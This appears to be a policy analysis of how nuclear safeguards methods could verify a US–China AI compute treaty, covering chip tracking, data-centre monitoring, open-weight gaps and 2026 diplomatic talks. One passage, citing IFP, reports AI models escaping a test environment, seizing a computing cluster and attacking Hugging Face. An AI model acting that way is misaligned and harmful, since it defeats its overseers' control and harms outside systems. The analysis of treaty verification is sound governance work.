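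*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that records a digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. Inspectors could later ask for the data behind randomly chosen fingerprints and have a secure facility check it. If the operator had misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, 3,200 requests would give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

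The gateway would make it hard to send out the results of hidden training, though it would not directly prevent the training. It might also leave evidence of theft if someone sent stolen weights over the monitored connections. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines network taps with repeated computation, physical monitoring and wiping the chips' memory.

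None of these devices can find an undeclared data centre. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem out, and so does *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design on the forum LessWrong. In a reply there, the designer calls the solutions "more politics-shaped than they are technology-shaped".

### Which checks fail first?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a treaty into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They sorted the measures from eight proposals by task and found 15 kinds of measure for monitored sites, 11 for new chips and 8 for hidden ones.

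Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors and a registry of chip locations. Six include tracking of chip production, but only three include inspections of chip factories and only two include limits on production. *Keep the Future Human* and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* include no measures for finding hidden chips.

For each task, Koopmanschap and Barten look for the compute threshold below which the measures stop working. They conclude that the search for hidden chips fails first, because satellites become unreliable at around 10,000 H100-equivalents.

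They expect the other two tasks to remain feasible at lower thresholds. Inspectors can track each new chip from the factory no matter how few chips a violation takes, although stealing enough in transit becomes easier as that number falls. At a monitored site, inspectors can watch every chip and shut the whole site down if they cannot resolve a doubt.

This is probably too optimistic about monitored sites. Measurement errors leave room for hidden work, especially at large sites. With a 5.9 per cent margin of error, the operator of Colossus 2 could hide the output of about 65,000 H100-equivalents, more than six times the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. Shutting the site down would remove the doubt, but governments would be reluctant to close a data centre worth billions of dollars. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, so their breaking points do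 not account for this reluctance.

### Which paths remain uncovered?

The table gives rough judgements of how well each group of measures would cover the main paths. "Good" means inspectors would have a realistic chance against a determined state, and "some" means the measure would help but has a known weakness. The open-weights and distillation columns assume the state does the remaining training on a small number of hidden chips.

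| Measure | Undeclared run | Removed or smuggled chips | Chips hidden before the treaty | Rented chips | Stolen weights | Open weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from factory to scrap | None | Good | None | None | None | None | None |
| Security features in new chips | Some | Some | None | Some | Some | None | None |
| Taps, sensors and repeated work at declared sites | Some | None | None | Some | Some | None | None |
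| Identity checks by cloud providers | None | None | None | Some | None | None | Some |
| Satellite images and electricity records | None | Large sites only | Large sites only | None | None | None | None |
| Strong security around weights | None | None | None | None | Some | None | None |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some | Little | Little |

Chip tracking is the only check rated "good", and it would need manufacturers' records and regular counts at declared sites. Taps and sensors can help with stolen weights only at the developer's data centre, before or during the theft.

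Open weights are the clearest gap in these checks. A state could download a published model and post-train it on 100 chips that it owned before the treaty. Inspectors would find no supplier to question, no missing chips and no building that stands out. A few trusted people could do the work, so even whistleblowers and spies would be unlikely to reveal it. Renting chips or using a declared data centre would subject the state to more checks, but it would have no reason to do either if its own chips were enough.

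Once a state has collected a model's answers for distillation or stolen its weights, inspectors face the same gap, because the state can do the remaining post-training out of sight.

A treaty could also fail to cover chips in countries that never joined it. A member state could rent those chips, and neither the provider nor its government would have any duty to tell inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative countries. This would shrink the gap but not remove the chips already elsewhere.

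They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can prepare defences before the same abilities spread. They do not expect it to prevent violations at a fixed level of ability for ever, because chips and algorithms keep improving. If governments needed more time, they could slow the spread of these abilities by limiting how many AI chips companies make or buy.

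## Could the method be applied to the states that lead in AI?

The IAEA does not carry out acquisition path analysis for the United States or China, the two countries that lead in AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows both to keep nuclear weapons, along with Russia, Britain and France. These five states have offered the agency only selected facilities to inspect.

The IAEA's diversion path analysis for them covers only the ways a state could secretly withdraw nuclear material from those facilities. In its example of an enrichment plant, the state could remove the natural uranium that feeds the plant, the low-enriched product, the depleted leftovers, or gas from the middle of the process. The analysis leaves out a second, secret plant because building one would not break the agreement.

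An AI treaty on these terms would exclude most of the paths open to the invented State A. If State A offered its one data centre for inspection, analysts would consider an undeclared run there and the removal of its chips. They would not consider the hidden site that received those chips, the smuggled chips or either path through model weights.

The IAEA treats the nuclear-weapon states differently partly because they already have the weapons that path analysis is meant to find routes to. Whether the United States and China are in the same position depends on which capability the treaty forbids. If no model has that capability yet, they resemble the industrial countries of the 1960s that could have built a bomb but had not, and a full analysis makes sense. If their companies' models already have it, there is no path left to analyse, and inspectors would have to monitor how the models are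 used.

Even limited agreements with the leading states could help inspectors check other countries. The IAEA uses what the nuclear-weapon states report under their Additional Protocols to check states with comprehensive agreements. In the same way, American records of chip sales would help inspectors estimate how many chips every other member has, even if the United States accepted no inspections at home.

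### Path analysis for nuclear-armed states

The Jülich researchers have run their software on an invented nuclear-armed state that never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan are real examples, and the IAEA inspects only the facilities, material and equipment listed in their agreements. The group updated its general network of the fuel cycle and had the software draw the paths automatically. The software handled this case, but a test on an invented state cannot show whether a real one would choose the same paths.

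In *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (2015), Allen, Dreicer and colleagues adapted the model to a state with weapons. The group, which included Jülich researchers and staff of British and American weapons laboratories, added two types of step to the usual four: diverting material from the military fuel cycle and processing it in military plants. Some of these steps may be legal, and a legal step stays in the network with a detection probability of 0 because inspectors have no reason to watch for it.

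Legal steps make a path harder to detect. Inspectors had a 49 per cent chance of detecting State A's removed-chips path, which has three steps. If the treaty let members build data centres without declaring them, only two of those steps would break the treaty, and the chance would fall to 36 per cent.

Allen and colleagues consider three situations. The AI counterparts in the table are illustrations.

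| Situation | What the model implies | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The state has a complete military fuel cycle, and inspectors see only civilian plants | The state would use its military plants, so checks on the civilian ones may be unnecessary | The treaty exempts military data centres, and the armed forces have enough chips of their own |
| The military fuel cycle has gaps | The state may be tempted to fill them from civilian plants, so inspectors should watch those | The treaty exempts military data centres, but the armed forces would need commercial chips |
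| A treaty covers military plants too | Inspectors need to do much more, and need a reliable account of past production | The treaty covers every data centre |

Governments would probably want to exempt military data centres. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute, so for now the middle row may describe AI best, and inspecting commercial sites would still be useful. The exemption would do more damage as armed forces bought more chips.

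### What an exercise with warheads found

In November 2014 Allen and colleagues tried the approach on warheads as well as material, in an exercise at the European Commission's research centre in Ispra, Italy. Two fictional states had agreed to cap their total arsenals and to deploy no more than 500 warheads each. Participants looked for ways one of them could cheat. In one example, the state loaded reserve warheads onto reserve aircraft, which raised its deployed force from 500 to 660 warheads. It had declared both the warheads and the aircraft, and they were legal as long as they stayed in reserve.

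An undeclared run in a declared data centre is much the same. The chips, the staff and most of the software are lawful, and the violation is what the state does with them.

The participants could not organise the analysis around a significant quantity, because none exists for warheads. One warhead over the limit might not threaten anybody, but it might be a sign of larger cheating. Allen and colleagues suggest two quantities, one that inspectors should be able to detect and another that would upset the balance between the states. An AI treaty could similarly set a low compute threshold for starting an investigation and a higher one for a response.

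The three grades were also less useful to analysts for nuclear-armed states. Such a state already knows how to build and deploy warheads, so the paths differ little in difficulty, and its budget may already cover much of the cost. A longer time can count for or against a path, because a state might want to deploy many warheads very quickly or might prefer to build up a hidden stock slowly.

For a leading AI state, the Jülich formula could stop working altogether. Such a state trains large models all the time, so an analyst might reasonably grade an undeclared run 0 for difficulty, time and cost, which would give it a length of 0. Even measuring paths against a fixed reference would not help, because that would mean dividing by zero.

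Routine work can also hide cheating. Many activities that would look suspicious in a country without nuclear weapons happen every day in a country that has them. Similarly, an order for 10,000 chips and a group of specialists who stop publishing might justify a question in a small country with no AI industry, but would be normal in the United States or China.

Allen and colleagues still found the analysis useful for deciding where checks would help most. In the exercise, that was the point where warheads are fitted to aircraft and missiles. If inspectors could keep undeclared warheads off delivery systems, they would not have to find every hidden warhead. For AI, inspectors might try to keep unapproved models off large data centres. A state could still post-train an open-weight model on 100 hidden chips, but it could not run the result at scale. This would help little if a few copies were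 enough to do serious harm.

### What would an AI inspectorate lack?

For the United States or China, an AI inspectorate would have little to enter under any of the IAEA's six state-specific factors.

| Factor | What the IAEA usually has | What an AI inspectorate would have |
|---|---|---|
| Type of agreement and conclusion about the state | A treaty in force and a conclusion every year | Neither |
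| Technical capabilities | Declarations, facility designs and the Physical Model | Outside estimates of chips and public tests of models |
| National accounting system | An authority that reports on nuclear material | Partial export and company records |
| Ability to use certain measures | Seals, cameras and remote monitoring | New devices that researchers have tested only on a small scale |
| Cooperation | Years of contact with officials and operators | A dialogue that began in 2026 |
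| Experience in the state | Past inspections | None |

A treaty would fill the first row and give inspectors a right to the information in the next two. It would require much more of governments than the IAEA did when it began planning safeguards for each state as a whole. Some members objected to that change, even though it added no new duties. The United States and China would have to accept inspectors in places where no inspector has ever had a right to go.

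Signing an agreement would not easily give governments a shared model of the technology. To write an AI version of the IAEA's Physical Model, they would need researchers at leading companies to explain how they train their best models, and the document would spread those methods. Allen and colleagues face a similar problem, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others make weapons. They suggest starting with generic models that reveal little. A generic AI model could describe chips, buildings and power in detail but represent training methods only as a range of possible compute requirements.

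An AI inspectorate could copy the method, but it would have no earlier inspections to show which anomalies are normal at a particular site. Building that experience takes time. The standard text for comprehensive safeguards agreements dates from 1971, and the IAEA put its first plan for a whole state into effect 30 years later.

The inspectorate would also need to find out what each state had done before the treaty. In the early 1990s, IAEA laboratories could challenge North Korea's first declaration because samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. Chips carry no such trace of past training runs, so inspectors would have to rely on records that the state could have edited.

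### When companies hold the capability

A safeguards agreement binds a government, which then requires plant operators to account for their nuclear material. In AI, the companies may know much more than their government. IFP warns that if a leading company automates its research, its internal models could move increasingly far ahead of its public ones. A company might then have a forbidden model before officials knew about it.

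Analysts would need to assess violations by a company separately from violations by its government, even where the steps are identical. If a company acted alone, detection would be more likely because its government could search its offices and question its staff. A government that had ordered the training run would instead help to conceal it.

The penalties would differ too. Deterring State A from an undeclared run required a 50 per cent chance of detection. Deterring a company that expected only a fine worth a tenth of its gain from the run would require a 91 per cent chance. National law could lower that figure by making executives personally liable or threatening the company's access to chips.

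The method also assumes that somebody decides to take each step. According to IFP, the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had first broken out of a test environment and taken over one of OpenAI's computing clusters. A list of paths for a leading AI state would need to include ones in which software takes computing power without permission, which has no nuclear equivalent.

### Who could see the list?

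A list of American paths would show which companies' weights are easiest to steal and which data centres could best hide a training run. China would learn a great deal from it, as the United States would from a list of Chinese paths. The IAEA keeps its plans internal, but in a treaty centred on two rivals, each would worry about the other's nationals on the treaty body's staff.

*Agreements Have a Clock* cites research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also endanger a country's security. Gan's model of an AI pause includes the resources spent on monitoring but not this danger. If lost secrecy cancelled a fifth of what each country gains from the agreement in his example, cooperation would stop being worthwhile after about 12 months instead of 18.9.

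The two governments could agree on a generic network and on rules for grading it, and then each analyse the other in private. Allen and colleagues think the United States and Russia probably already do this kind of analysis for arms control. They think the main benefit of a formal method is the common framework it gives states with less experience. Negotiators could use the private analyses to decide which inspections to ask for, although the analyses would not produce one agreed ranking. Each side would still have to protect its secrets during those inspections.

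### Proposals for a mandate

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency that would harmonise and monitor countries' rules for advanced AI. A separate agreement would deny advanced chips to countries without approved rules. This gives chip importers a reason to join, but the United States designs most of the chips, and China is trying to do without them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on the "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it may buy under licence. He thinks China's own chips are many years behind, so the threat of losing access to foreign chips might still influence China for a while. An agency that mainly checks national rules would also have trouble finding activity that a government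 hides.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further. It would set up a technical body to track chips, approve training runs and inspect sites, under a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes closest to giving path analysts the rights they need. But either country could veto tighter limits on itself, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

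The AI Futures Project's Plan A spreads the work over more time. In Gan's summary, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause they would declare their compute, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, train models only in audited clusters and make their research transparent.

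Six years between the agreement and the pause would give inspectors some of the experience they lack. The schedule could still be too slow, since leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to fully automate their research by 2028, before the agreement begins. The pause may also be too long, since it would last about three times as long as cooperation remains worthwhile in Gan's example. It would therefore need far better terms than he assumes.

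Transparent research would help path analysts by making secret training methods harder to hide, but it would also help the country that is behind learn from the leader. In Gan's model, the leader has less time to respond to cheating when ideas spread faster.

IFP recommends preparing without waiting for a treaty. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would lead a consortium with industry to develop verification devices, run hardware testbeds and build a data centre whose activity outsiders could verify. Intelligence agencies would develop ways of monitoring foreign compute without the monitored country's help. Any of the three proposals could use these tools, but the plan would not create a right to install them abroad. IFP also wants tighter chip controls to extend the American lead, and China may find it hard to see the two policies together as cooperation.

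### US–China talks up to the end of November 2026

The United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former American officials told Chow that the talks could help Washington understand China's advances and vulnerabilities, which is also a reason for Beijing to be careful about what it shares.

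The first session of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. According to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", because the Trump administration prefers that term. Neither passage mentions inspections, declarations of compute or limits on training.

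On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened controls on chips for China and on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The Chinese account of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November included a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

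Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how it would work.

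Trump's own position is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that both leaders want regulations. VOA reports that he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, but gave neither the power to inspect.

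The exchange on testing would help path analysts more than any other part of the US–China dialogue, because they need an agreed capability test to define an end point. IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures as well. The two governments could begin by comparing how they count chips, which would commit neither to a limit.
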